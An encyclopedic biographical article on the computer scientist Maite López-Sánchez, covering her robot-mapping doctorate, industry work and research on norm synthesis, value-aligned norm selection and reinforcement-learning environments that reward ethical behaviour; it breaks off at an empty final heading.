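# Maite López-Sánchez: career and research on multi-agent systems at the University of Barcelona

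## Education, industry and career at the University of Barcelona

Maite López-Sánchez is a computer scientist and full professor at the University of Barcelona. She works on multi-agent systems and on keeping software's behaviour in line with moral values. She is best known for research with Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA), a Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) centre just outside Barcelona, and with their shared doctoral students. They have written programs that create rules for groups of agents, designed learning environments in which ethical behaviour is rewarded most, and built tools for Decidim, the platform Barcelona uses to collect citizens' proposals.

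In López-Sánchez's research, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions. In a multi-agent system, several agents act and affect one another, as cars do at a junction. A norm, such as "give way to the right", is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids an action in given circumstances. Moral values are principles, such as respect or fairness, by which people judge actions good or bad. Value alignment is the agreement between these values and what an agent or a set of norms brings about. Many of the agents in her later research use reinforcement learning, which means they find out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to outcomes, so the designer's choice determines what the agent learns to pursue.

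López-Sánchez studied computer science at the Autonomous University of Barcelona from 1989 to 1994. For her final-year project, she designed an environment for developing expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from if-then rules. She then took doctoral courses at the same university and at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia until 1996, when she completed a master's thesis on cooperating robots that map unknown surroundings. Her page at the Universitat de Barcelona lists this degree as an M.Sc. in computer science, while the university's official staff record lists it as a master's in computer vision. From January to June 1998 she was a visiting researcher at the robotics laboratory of the University of Southern California, where she and Gaurav Sukhatme and George Bekey wrote a report on mapping outdoor terrain for path planning. She received her doctorate at IIIA on 24 September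 1999 with the thesis *Approaches to Map Generation by means of Collaborative Autonomous Robots*, supervised by Ramon López de Màntaras, a researcher at the institute.

### One map from several unreliable robots

A robot that works out its position by counting the turns of its wheels becomes less accurate the farther it travels. The doctoral project used several cheap robots rather than a better, more expensive one, measured how wrong their position estimates were, and incorporated that error into the map.

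López-Sánchez, López de Mántaras and Sierra presented *Incremental map generation by low cost robots based on possibility/necessity grids* at the 1997 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and the paper went online in 2013. It describes robots 21 centimetres long and 15 wide. Josep Amat of the Polytechnic University of Catalonia supervised their construction. They ran at up to 0.6 metres a second for about half an hour, so they could cover roughly a kilometre per outing. When the infrared sensors detected a wall, the robot followed it. Otherwise it moved partly at random, with turns of 45 or 90 degrees. The designers set three frequencies for these turns, which they labelled "anxious", "normal" and "routine", and combined each with a tendency to turn left or right at obstacles. This made six kinds of robot, and the designers hoped that a mixed group would cover more ground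 than identical robots.

When two robots met, they exchanged the maps they had recorded so far. Some robots would never get back to the host computer that assembled the overall map, but the host could still recover part of a lost robot's data from any returning robot that had met it. Each robot also carried an emitter that signalled priority to the right, a norm built into the hardware some years before López-Sánchez began studying norms.

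The researchers measured the robots' movement errors before any mapping. Each robot made 20 runs of every type: straight for 10 feet, straight for 20, and a turn of 45 degrees to either side followed by 10 feet straight. The end points followed a normal distribution both along the path and across it. After 10 feet (about three metres), 95% of them fell within a rectangle that averaged 2.5 inches along the path and 11 inches across it, so distance was fairly reliable but direction was not. The rectangle grew in proportion to the distance covered. Turning added an error of about 2 degrees, always towards the same side for a given robot, so a 45-degree turn might end up as 43 degrees to the right or 47 to the left. When a robot followed a wall, the sideways error stopped growing because the robot kept a nearly constant distance from the wall.

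The host divided the floor into a grid of small cells and stored two numbers between 0 and 1 for each cell. The possibility of a wall, Π, is the degree to which a wall there is consistent with the evidence. The necessity, N, is the degree to which the evidence implies one. The necessity of a wall equals 1 minus the possibility that there is no wall. Every cell starts with Π = 1 and N = 0, meaning that a wall is entirely possible but nothing yet supports it.

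López-Sánchez and colleagues gave that starting pair as their reason for choosing possibility theory over probability. A single probability needs a starting value, commonly 0.5, which is also the right value for a cell where plenty of evidence balances. Using two numbers distinguishes a lack of evidence from balanced evidence.

The values then change as reports come in. When a robot has detected a wall, the host leaves Π at 1 and raises N in all the cells under the error rectangle, most at the centre and less towards the edges, so that the values form a small pyramid. When a robot has passed through without detecting anything, N stays at 0 and the host lowers Π instead, again most at the centre. The size of the change depends on how uncertain the robot's position was at that moment:

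height = 1 − (current error ÷ maximum allowed error)

With no error, the centre of a wall pyramid would reach N = 1. At the maximum error, the report adds nothing. Reaching that limit was also the signal for a robot to return, since anything it recorded afterwards would have been useless.

Because these pyramids overlap, the host also needs rules for combining them, and the right rule depends on where the readings come from. Successive readings along one stretch of wall by one robot share the same accumulated error, so they are hardly separate evidence, and the host keeps only the highest value of N. For points along a free path, it keeps the lowest Π. Two independent detections of the same wall ought to strengthen each other, so the host combines them with the probabilistic sum, x + y − xy. If one detection gives a cell N = 0.5 and another gives it 0.6, the sum is 0.8, whereas the maximum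 would be 0.6. The paper justifies the sum as an instance of Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine independent evidence in the theory of belief functions, and the maximum as a cautious choice for evidence that is not independent. It gives no rule for a cell that one robot reported as wall and another drove through, although errors of this size are bound to produce such conflicts.

The published test of the grid was a simulation. Three robots left the same point and explored until their accumulated error passed the limit. They then delivered partial maps, which the host merged into one, with walls and paths shaded by certainty. The researchers did not measure how closely the map matched the true layout or run a probabilistic grid on the same data. They argued for the method from its design, because each cell needs only values from its neighbours, the computation is simple, and the paths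 a robot has travelled count as evidence of free space.

At the time, the physical robots still used an older method based on wall contours. López-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledged that it had to process the whole map at once and that they had resorted to ad hoc fixes to complete it. The main journal article on the troupe appeared in *Autonomous Robots* in 1998, according to *Scientific Publications*, the Universitat de Barcelona's list of her work, with Francesc Esteva and Amat as further co-authors. In that version, the host fuses the partial maps, aligns them and fills in the gaps with fuzzy techniques, which allow a statement such as "these two segments are the same wall" to be true to a degree.

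### iSOCO and Quotes

After her doctorate, López-Sánchez was research manager from 1999 to 2003 at iSOCO (Intelligent Software Components), a company that applied artificial intelligence to business software.

Her first project there was zzBot, a search engine specialising in pages written in Spanish. She directed its research and development, and the web portal ya.com used it for several years. Two conference papers from 2000 deal with how agents inside the engine communicated. The staff record of the Universitat de Barcelona also lists smaller commissions, several of which she led with her colleague Jesús Cerquides. One of them, iShop, was a 2001 prototype that filled a shopping basket from competing online supermarkets according to price, delivery and availability. Another sorted and forwarded incoming e-mail for a CSIC residence based on the meaning of the messages. These were applied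 projects for paying clients, and little of the work appears in the scientific literature.

Quotes was a negotiation tool for industrial procurement, in which a company buys goods from suppliers that compete for the order. López-Sánchez, Rodríguez-Aguilar, Cerquides, Antonio Reyes-Moro and David Gutiérrez-Magallanes presented it at a workshop in Munich in 2001 and at a conference in Ciudad Real in 2002. In 2003 they published a case study of it in *Group Decision and Negotiation*, on adding decision support to purchasing software. Four of the five published another article in 2007, on assisted negotiation in real procurement.

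These were among the first works López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar wrote together. The University of Barcelona's publication list includes nothing by the pair before 2001. Its entries for that year are two presentations on procurement and a July report, written with Francesc Pinyol and Xavier Noria, on software for agent-based simulation.

López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar were almost certainly colleagues at iSOCO. The University of Barcelona's staff record lists Quotes as an iSOCO project that ran from 2001 to 2003 with Rodríguez-Aguilar as its head, and López-Sánchez was the firm's research manager in the same years. The dates of his employment there are less clear. His own page lists a 2001 doctorate in artificial intelligence from the Autonomous University of Barcelona and his current post at IIIA, but does not mention iSOCO.

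SimWeb, a European project that ran from 2002 to 2005, used multi-agent simulation to explore business models for the internet. López-Sánchez, Rodríguez-Aguilar, Noria and the sociologist Nigel Gilbert published simulations of the online news and music markets in 2004 and 2005. By 2006 López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar were writing with a doctoral student, Eva Bou, about agent institutions that adjust their own norms.

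### The University of Barcelona

López-Sánchez probably joined the University of Barcelona between 2003, when she left iSOCO, and 2005, the year of the earliest student projects she supervised there. Neither her page nor the staff record has a date for her arrival. One of these projects simulated road traffic with agents, and another dealt with collective movement in formation, the topic of her last robotics papers, published in 2006.

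The rector, Joan Guàrdia Olmos, appointed López-Sánchez *catedrática*, or full professor, by a resolution of 19 May 2023. Spain's official gazette, BOE (2023), published the appointment on 1 June. The post is in the area of computer science and artificial intelligence, in the Department of Mathematics and Computer Science, where she still works.

She belongs to two research groups, WAI (Volume Visualization and Artificial Intelligence) and CLiC, the university's centre for language and computation. Volume visualization is the display of three-dimensional data such as medical scans, and in 2005 she joined WAI's members in their work on classifying such data with machine learning. CSIC recognises WAI as an associated unit of IIIA, one of its institutes, which means that the group is formally attached to IIIA while its members keep their university posts. López-Sánchez was an adjunct scientist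 at IIIA from 28 February 2014 to 1 June 2020 and became the researcher responsible for the unit the next day.

The arrangement formalized a collaboration that was by then almost twenty years old. Much of the collaboration has involved doctoral students. Javier Morales and Marc Serramià, who worked on norms, and Manel Rodríguez Soto, who worked on reinforcement learning, all took their doctorates at the University of Barcelona, and Rodríguez-Aguilar counts them among his former students.

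Of the research projects that López-Sánchez lists as current on her Universitat de Barcelona page, two were still within their funding period in December 2026:

- *Learning ethics to guide AI decisions*, a project in CSIC's Momentum programme, which she co-leads, runs from 20 November 2024 to 19 December 2028.
- ANNOTATE-SenSIT, under the linguist Maria Taulé, runs from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2028 and combines speech, images, text and sensor data, with attention to cases where the people who label the data disagree.

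A third, ACISUD, applied computational intelligence to sustainable development under Christian Blum and Rodríguez-Aguilar, and reached its planned end on 31 August 2026.

From 2006 to 2024, López-Sánchez coordinated the University of Barcelona's part of a master's degree in artificial intelligence that it offers jointly with the Polytechnic University of Catalonia and Rovira i Virgili University in Tarragona. She has served on the boards of the Catalan Association of Artificial Intelligence (ACIA) and the European Association for Multi-Agent Systems (EURAMAS), where she is now an emeritus director.

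Her longest service has been to AAMAS, the main international conference on agents and multi-agent systems, for which she has reviewed papers since its first edition in 2002. In 2022 the conference gave her its award for best senior programme committee member. Senior members oversee other reviewers and recommend which papers to accept. The conference commended her again in 2023, according to Universitat de Barcelona's *Community Service*. She also helped organise the 2011 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Barcelona, and has examined doctoral theses at universities including Galway and New Zealand's Otago.

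## Rules for societies of software agents

A designer usually writes the rules of a multi-agent system in advance, as López-Sánchez and her colleagues did when they gave their mapping robots a signal for priority to the right. Such rules work only while the agents and their surroundings stay roughly as the designer expected. From the mid-2000s onwards, López-Sánchez supervised doctoral theses in which her students automated more and more of the designer's work. They first developed programs that adjust existing rules, then programs that write new ones, and finally a way to choose among proposed rules by the moral values the rules promote.

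### Adjusting rules that people wrote

López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar supervised Eva Bou's thesis, *Autonomic Electronic Institutions*. An electronic institution is a software environment that sets what agents may do in it, as an auction house does for bidders. "Autonomic" means that the system manages itself. Bou gave her institutions goals, and they changed their own norms when the agents' behaviour led away from those goals. By 2009 she was working with Jaime Simão Sichman to adapt the institutions to populations of agents that do not all behave alike.

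Jordi Campos, a student of López-Sánchez and Marc Esteva, designed 2-LAMA, an architecture in which an "assistance layer" of agents adapts the organisation and norms of the ordinary agents below it as conditions change. He tested it on simulated peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another instead of fetching it from a central server. The Universitat de Barcelona's publication list includes a 2009 comparison with BitTorrent, a widely used file-sharing protocol, and a 2010 paper on adapting norms by case-based reasoning, which reuses what worked in similar situations. Campos defended his thesis in July 2011. Pablo Almajano's 2014 thesis, supervised by López-Sánchez and Inmaculada Rodríguez, used 3D virtual worlds to let people take part in electronic institutions, including a market for water rights.

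### IRON: norms out of collisions

Adaptation starts from existing norms. Jan Koeppen, a master's student of López-Sánchez, worked on generating new ones in 2009, and Javier Morales studied the same problem for his doctorate under López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford and Wamberto Vasconcelos of Aberdeen joined them. Morales's thesis, *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, is dated October 2015 on its title page, but he defended it in February 2016, according to López-Sánchez's page *Maite Lopez-Sanchez's Students*. He dedicated it to the memory of Esteva, who had also advised him.

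Norm synthesis is the automatic creation of a set of norms that prevents conflicts among agents. A designer can do it before the system starts, but only with a full description of every state the system might reach. That is impractical in an open system, where agents built by different people come and go. The agents can also agree on norms among themselves, but only if every agent is able and willing to take part. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2013), by Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues, instead presents IRON (Intelligent Robust On-line Norm synthesis), a program that monitors the agents from outside while they run and issues norms to them.

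IRON describes, from one agent's point of view, the circumstances in which a norm applies. In the main example, the agents are cars at a simulated junction. Each car perceives the cell to its left, the one in front and the one to its right. A cell is empty or holds a car heading in one of four directions.

IRON begins without any norms. At every tick of the simulation, it compares each local view of the junction with the view one tick earlier. When it finds a collision, it uses the change between the two views to create a norm, such as an obligation to stop in the situation that led to the crash. This step also relies on case-based reasoning, since a norm that prevents a conflict in one situation will probably work in a similar one.

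The new norm takes effect at once, and IRON starts to keep two scores for it. Effectiveness measures what happens when cars follow the norm, and necessity measures what happens when they break it. In the experiments, the formulas were:

effectiveness = safe applications ÷ (safe applications + 5 × applications that led to a collision)

necessity = 2 × harmful violations ÷ (2 × harmful violations + harmless violations)

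If cars apply a norm ten times and collide once, its effectiveness is 9 ÷ (9 + 5), or about 0.64. If they break it ten times and collide three times, its necessity is 6 ÷ (6 + 7), or about 0.46. Each result enters a moving average, so old evidence gradually loses weight. Evidence for necessity comes only from cars that disobey, so if every car complied, IRON could not tell whether a norm was needed.

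IRON deactivates a norm if either score stays below 0.2 over a set period, with some allowance for fluctuation. If a whole family of similar norms keeps both scores above 0.6, IRON replaces the family with one broader norm. For example, one norm might require a car to stop when it perceives right-bound cars in all three cells, and another might differ only in that the right-hand cell is empty. The broader norm drops the condition on the right-hand cell. IRON keeps the specific norms in memory, so it can restore those that still do well if the broad one performs badly.

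Morales and colleagues tested this on a grid of 19 by 19 cells with two crossing roads. Three cars entered at every tick and followed random routes, which kept between 41% and 48% of the cells occupied. In the main experiment, the cars ignored the norms in 30% of their decisions. The 216 possible norms can form more than 10^65 sets, yet all 100 runs reached a stable set that prevented collisions as long as cars complied. Average effectiveness was 89.73% and average necessity was 73.15%. Effectiveness stayed below 100% because IRON cannot identify which norm was at fault in a collision, so it lowers the score of every norm involved.

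In one typical run, the first collision happened at tick 13, and IRON created its last new norm at tick 3,215. By tick 3,349 it had tried 16 norms and 20 sets of norms and had arrived at a set of four. These four then stayed unchanged for 10,000 ticks, which was the criterion for success. The table gives directions as the stopping car perceives them.

| A car must stop when it perceives | Effectiveness | Necessity |
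|---|---|---|
| a right-bound car to its left | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| left-bound cars to its left and in front | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| right-bound cars in front and to its right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| a car in front, heading the same way | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The norm in the top row gives priority to traffic from the left. The one in the bottom row amounts to keeping a distance. Its necessity is low because cars can usually break it without harm, though a violation occasionally causes a crash.

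IRON succeeded in every run when cars broke the norms up to half of the time, less often at higher rates, and never above 80%. Even at the lower rates, 100 runs produced about 20 different sets of norms, so the rules a society ends up with depend partly on chance.

Morales and colleagues also compared the four norms with traffic lights. A trip without stops took 19 ticks on average. Trips took 27.1 ticks under the norms and 46.1 under the lights, so the lights caused more than three times as much delay. The lights were easy to beat, though, because they gave green to only one of the four approaches at a time, whereas many real junctions let opposite directions go together.

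In his thesis, Morales placed IRON in a family of five methods. BASE, the simplest, looks only for norms that work. IRON and SIMON also keep the set of norms small, so that agents have less to process. Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues presented SIMON in *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2014). It generalises norms less cautiously than IRON and revises those that turn out too broad. LION is also designed to leave agents as much freedom as possible. DESMON lets a designer choose how much evidence a norm needs before it takes effect.

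The methods also work outside traffic. *Using IRON to Build Frictionless On-line Communities* (2015), by Morales, Mendizabal and colleagues, applied IRON to online communities, which typically rely on human moderators and norms set by the owner. In these communities, a user's complaint about a post can be treated like a collision in traffic. In 2018, the group published a method that works before the system starts and looks for evolutionarily stable norms, which agents have no incentive to abandon once most others comply.

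### Choosing norms by moral values

IRON still needs a person to define what counts as a conflict. That is easy at a junction, but people also judge rules by whether they are fair or respect freedom, and a rule that promotes one of these aims can undermine the other. Marc Serramià addressed this problem in his thesis *Value-aligned norm selection*, supervised by López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar and defended in October 2021. He assumed that people or programs had already proposed a list of norms and asked which of them a society should adopt.

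The thesis won the Catalan Association of Artificial Intelligence's Marc Esteva prize for the best doctoral thesis in the 2022 call. Serramià also received one of the 2023 awards for young computer scientists from the Spanish Computer Science Society and the BBVA Foundation. He is most likely now a postdoctoral researcher at IIIA. López-Sánchez lists him at King's College London, but that entry is probably old, since he published from City, University of London, in 2023 and wrote a workshop paper with López-Sánchez and one of her Barcelona students in 2025.

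*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramià, López-Sánchez and colleagues, 2018) describes three relations that cannot hold between any two norms in an acceptable set. Two norms exclude each other if they cannot both be in force, and they are substitutable if either could replace the other. One norm generalises another if it already covers the other's cases, as requiring a customs form from all travellers covers requiring one from foreigners.

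Serramià and his colleagues used an airport border as their example. In a reduced version, the authorities have four candidate norms:

- A: everyone may cross freely.
- B: everyone must show a passport.
- C: everyone must pass a security check.
- D: everyone must fill in a customs form.

Norm A promotes free movement, and the other three promote safety. A cannot be combined with any of the others, so the choice is between A alone and some or all of the checks. A norm requiring an identity card would be substitutable with B, so no set could contain both. The society in the example prefers free movement to safety.

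The 2018 method turns this preference into numbers. A value's worth is the total worth of the values immediately below it plus a random amount of up to 1, which prevents ties. If the amount is always 1, safety is worth 1 and free movement 2. To score a norm, the method multiplies each value's worth by the degree to which the norm promotes it, from −1 to 1, and adds the results. A set's score is the sum of its norms' scores. If each norm fully promotes its own value and has no effect on the other, A scores 2 and B, C and D together score 3, so the method selects the checks even though the society prefers free movement.

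In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramià, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2020) criticised their 2018 method because a value can win simply by having many norms support it. Their example leaves out demotion, which that method can also count. If each check fully demotes free movement, each check scores 1 − 2 = −1. If free crossing likewise demotes safety, A scores 2 − 1 = 1 and wins. The bias therefore arises when norms support a lesser value without counting against a greater one.

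The 2020 method needs only a yes or no on whether each norm promotes each value, not a degree of promotion. It sorts the norms into classes by the values they promote, then ranks sets by how many norms they have in the top class. If sets tie, it compares the next class down, and so on. A has one norm in the top class and none below, written (1, 0), so it ranks higher than the three checks, which have (0, 3).

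Each additional norm doubles the number of possible sets, so comparing them one by one soon becomes impractical. Serramià and colleagues instead express the choice as an optimisation problem for standard software. Each norm becomes a variable with the value 1 if it is in the set and 0 if not. Norms in the lowest class have a weight of 1, and a norm in any higher class weighs one more than all the norms below it together:

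maximise 4A + B + C + D

subject to A + B ≤ 1, A + C ≤ 1 and A + D ≤ 1

Free crossing gives a total of 4 and the three checks give 3. Serramià and colleagues proved that the weights always reproduce the dictionary ranking. In 2018, they had used the same kind of software on 27,000 test problems without moral values. The hardest cases took about seven seconds for 1,000 norms and under five minutes for 5,000, and adding moral values made little difference to the running time.

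A drawback of the dictionary order is that no number of safety norms can outweigh a single norm for free movement, even if the society prefers free movement only slightly. Many people who put free movement first would still object to a border with no checks. Serramià's thesis also contains a version with graded labels for promotion and demotion, which keeps some of the detail lost with a plain yes or no.

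Both methods take it as given which norms promote which values. Serramià, Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, derived these links from moral judgements of actions. For each value, they rate how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is not to, both from −1 to 1. The degree to which an obligation promotes the value is then:

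promotion = (rating for performing − rating for not performing) ÷ 2

A prohibition has the same number with the opposite sign, and a permission has a fraction of it that the decision-maker chooses.

In their running example, agents find rubbish in their way, and their society gives civility a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1. For civility, clearing the rubbish rates 0.8 and leaving it rates 0, so an obligation to clear it promotes civility by 0.4. For timeliness, clearing it rates −0.5 and leaving it rates 0.5, so the obligation demotes timeliness by 0.5. The obligation therefore scores 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clear all the rubbish in sight scores 0 because it takes more time, and permission to kick the rubbish aside scores −1. The society should therefore oblige agents to clear only the rubbish in their way. Because this method again adds up scores, it can favour a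 value that many norms support.

### Who supplies the values?

The outcome of all these methods depends on which values someone enters and how those values are ranked. If the society at the border preferred safety, the 2020 method would select the three checks instead of free crossing.

Serramià and colleagues illustrated this in 2023 with answers from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic to the European Values Study, a large survey. They considered two values, religion and permissiveness, and asked whether each country should permit or prohibit justified divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. The weight of religion was the share of respondents who called it important in their lives (31% in Sweden, 72% in Albania and 22% in the Czech Republic), and the weight of permissiveness was the remaining share. They based the ratings of the two actions on religious and non-religious respondents'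 views of divorce and of homosexual couples as parents.

Permission to adopt scored 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56 for Sweden, 0.07 for the Czech Republic, and −0.62 for Albania. The method recommended permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

The values have very little effect on the result of this calculation. Their weights are the two groups' shares of respondents, so the score is just the average answer of everyone surveyed. In Albania, even the "permissiveness" ratings were negative for both actions, because they came from non-religious people who also disapproved. The case study mainly shows that a law based on average opinion will reflect that opinion, including where it would deny a minority the right to adopt.

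Serramià and colleagues presented the survey as an illustration and did not defend their choice of values in detail. They acknowledged that the method assumes a known value system and that finding out what a society values is still an open problem. They pointed to research, some of it by López-Sánchez, on identifying individuals' values and merging them into a shared system. In 2018 they had suggested another source, the programme of a democratically elected government, for cases such as the French consultation site Parlement et Citoyens, which had collected 1,411 proposals for legislation by November 2017.

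These replies give the choice of values a democratic basis, but they do not protect a minority from the norms that a majority prefers. Protecting the minority would require another constraint on the optimisation, such as a right that no selected norm may infringe.

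## Environments in which learning agents act ethically

A norm influences an agent that learns by reinforcement only if breaking it reduces the agent's reward. Manel Rodriguez-Soto, who first came to IIIA as an undergraduate intern in 2017, worked out how large that reduction has to be. López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar supervised his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (2023).

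Other researchers had mostly left an agent's owner to find a learning method that would make the agent behave well. Rodriguez-Soto made the environment's designer responsible for the agent's behaviour instead. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and the optimal policy earns the most reward over time. The designer sets the rewards so that the optimal policy is also ethical. Any agent that learns its optimal policy will then act ethically, whichever learning method its owner chooses.

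### How much the ethical reward must count

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), Rodriguez-Soto, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar start from two separate rewards: an individual reward, which measures how well the agent does its own task, such as reaching a destination quickly, and an ethical reward, which measures how well its conduct accords with a moral value. A policy's individual return and ethical return are the totals of these rewards that it earns on average. A policy is ethical if no other policy has a higher ethical return. It is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest individual return among the ethical policies.

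Standard learning algorithms handle only one reward, so the designer merges the two:

total reward = individual reward + w × ethical reward

The researchers call this step ethical embedding and the result an ethical environment. The difficulty is finding a large enough weight w.

In an invented example, an agent can follow a policy that ignores ethics, with an individual return of 10 and an ethical return of 0, or an ethical policy, with an individual return of 7 and an ethical return of 4. With the ethical return weighted by w, the totals are 10 and 7 + 4w, so the ethical policy has the higher total only if w is above 0.75. If w is exactly 0.75, the totals are equal and the agent might learn either policy.

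A partly ethical policy with returns of 8 and 1 would beat the policy that ignores ethics only when w exceeds 2, but the ethical policy beats the partly ethical one whenever w exceeds one third. The partly ethical policy is therefore never the best, and the designer can ignore it. The policies that are best for at least one weight make up the convex hull, so named because they lie on the outer edge of a plot of all the policies' returns.

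The algorithm computes the relevant part of this hull and selects the policy with the best ethical return. It then looks for a weight at which that policy beats all others on the hull, whatever state the agent starts from. In the 2022 journal version, the researchers noted that comparing that policy with the one that has the second-best ethical return is enough to find the smallest such weight.

They also proved that a sufficient weight always exists if the environment is finite and at least one ethical policy is possible. An unethical policy may earn more total reward at a low weight, but its ethical return is lower, so an ethical policy overtakes it once w is large enough. There are only finitely many policies to overtake, so the largest of the weights needed is sufficient for all of them.

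### Rubbish on the way to work

The test was the Public Civility Game, in which two agents cross a small grid to their destinations and the one on the left finds rubbish blocking its way. Only this agent learns. It receives 20 points at its destination and loses 1 point for every step before that. On the ethical side, it loses 10 points if it throws the rubbish at the other agent and gains 10 if it puts the rubbish in a bin. Three policies make up the hull:

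| What the agent does | Individual return | Penalties | Praise | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish, even at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent but does not use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Taking the rubbish to the bin earns 2.4 instead of 10 because later rewards count for less. With w set to 0.71, an agent learned to do this through Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action. If a designer had guessed 0.5, the agent would have broken no norm but left the rubbish where it was.

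The 2021 paper had separate penalties and praise, but it assumed the size of each. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramià and colleagues (2022) derived these sizes from a definition of a moral value. They drew on philosophers who hold that some acts, such as charity, are good without being obligatory. On this view, a list of duties cannot fully capture a value, so the team defined a value as a set of norms together with a function that rates actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy).

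The agent loses 1 point for each norm it violates and gains points equal to the rating of each praiseworthy act it performs. It loses no points for acts that are blameworthy but permitted, because the researchers did not want to restrict it further. An ethical policy never incurs a penalty and collects as much praise as any policy can. A policy therefore cannot qualify as ethical by doing many good deeds while ignoring some duties.

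When rewards of 1 replaced rewards of 10, the weight required in the same game rose from 0.7 to 7. The reported training run seems to have kept the old scale, since it used a weight of 0.71 and reached an ethical return of 2.4. On the new scale, 0.71 would have been far too low, because throwing the rubbish yields the most reward at weights up to 5.2. Critics of weighted sums had already complained that the scale of the rewards heavily influences what an agent learns. Ethical embedding still depends on that scale, but it calculates the weight that a given scale requires.

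Rodriguez-Soto's thesis adds a case closer to an actual product, a conversational agent that surveys people while they play a game. The agent's individual objective is to collect as much information as possible, and the moral value it is meant to follow is respect. In tests with a simulated user, the agent learned to ask questions respectfully while still pursuing answers.

### Several agents, several values

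When several agents learn at once, the best policy for each may depend on what the others do. The usual goal is then a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Multi-Agent Environments* (2023), Rodriguez-Soto, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar identified a family of multi-agent environments for which they could still guarantee ethical behaviour.

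They tested the method on the Ethical Gathering Game, in which agents collect apples to survive but some are much better at it than others. The moral value is beneficence, and efficient agents can help the rest through a shared donation box. In a game with two agents on a 3-by-4 grid, the agents learned to make up for the inequality.

The other extension concerns value systems, which are sets of moral values ranked by preference. In February 2026, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues published a method for environments with several ranked values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*. It combines multi-objective reinforcement learning with linear programming, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. The method ranks policies in the same dictionary order that Serramià used for sets of norms, so a lower-ranked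 value matters only when policies tie on the higher ones.

The example is an autonomous vehicle with three values: safety, comfort and achievement. Achievement stands for the vehicle's individual objective, so the designer can rank the task against safety and comfort. The vehicle learned different behaviour for different rankings of the values. The researchers also used an artificial environment to measure how the computation needed for the guarantee changes as the number of values increases.

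In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues doubt that a single reward is adequate for aligning an agent, and recommend keeping objectives separate. Ethical embedding keeps them separate only while the designer works out the weights, after which the agent learns from a single reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues accept this because it lets ordinary algorithms learn in the environment and leaves the agent's owner no separate ethical objective to ignore. An owner who can add rewards during training could still upset the balance between the objectives.

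### Giving up proof for scale

The exact method depends on algorithms that become impractical in large environments. For his doctorate at IIIA, Arnau Mayoral-Macau has been working on a version for deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks let an agent generalise to new situations. He described the first year of this project in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* in May 2025.

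Later in 2025, in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto, López-Sánchez and colleagues applied this version to a gathering game with five agents and more than 10^64 possible states. An efficient agent had an 85% chance of picking up an apple and an inefficient one 15%. Each agent needed 40 apples to survive a 500-step season. An agent that already had enough received 0.7 points of ethical reward for donating an apple and lost 1 point for taking one from the box.

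The researchers trained the agents with an algorithm that always puts the ethical reward first and used the resulting behaviour as a reference. They then searched for the weight by repeated halving. They knew that 0 was too low and assumed that 10 was high enough, so they trained a new set of agents with a weight of 5 and compared their ethical return with the reference. If the return was close enough, they moved to the lower half of the range, and otherwise to the upper half. After six rounds, the remaining range was narrower than 0.2, and they took its upper end as the weight.

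Finally, they trained agents independently of one another in the finished environments. The table shows how often all five survived, compared with agents trained without any ethical reward.

| Population | Weight found | All survive without ethical reward | All survive in the ethical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 efficient, 3 inefficient | 2.5 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 efficient, 1 inefficient | 1.72 | 66% | 98% |

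The efficient agents learned to donate their surplus, and agents took apples from the box only when they did not have enough. Each environment required seven long training runs before any agent could learn in it.

The search for a low weight also has a practical purpose, because too large a weight can make an agent worse at its own task without making it more ethical. In a related experiment in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) trained one agent with a very large weight and again with a weight of 1.6. Its ethical return was about 20 both times, but its individual return was −250 with the large weight and −180 with the small one.

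Mayoral-Macau and his colleagues acknowledge that their approach only estimates the weight and cannot guarantee that agents will behave ethically. The exact method for several agents requires every agent to see the whole environment and to have a best behaviour that does not depend on the others. It also requires a learning algorithm that is certain to converge on the optimum, and the researchers know of no deep learning algorithm with that property. Even their definition of an ethical environment for several agents requires only that at least one equilibrium be ethical, so agents might settle into another. The evidence is now experimental and comes from variants of a single game. The researchers say that other multi-agent environments with ethical objectives still have to be built.

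### What the guarantee covers

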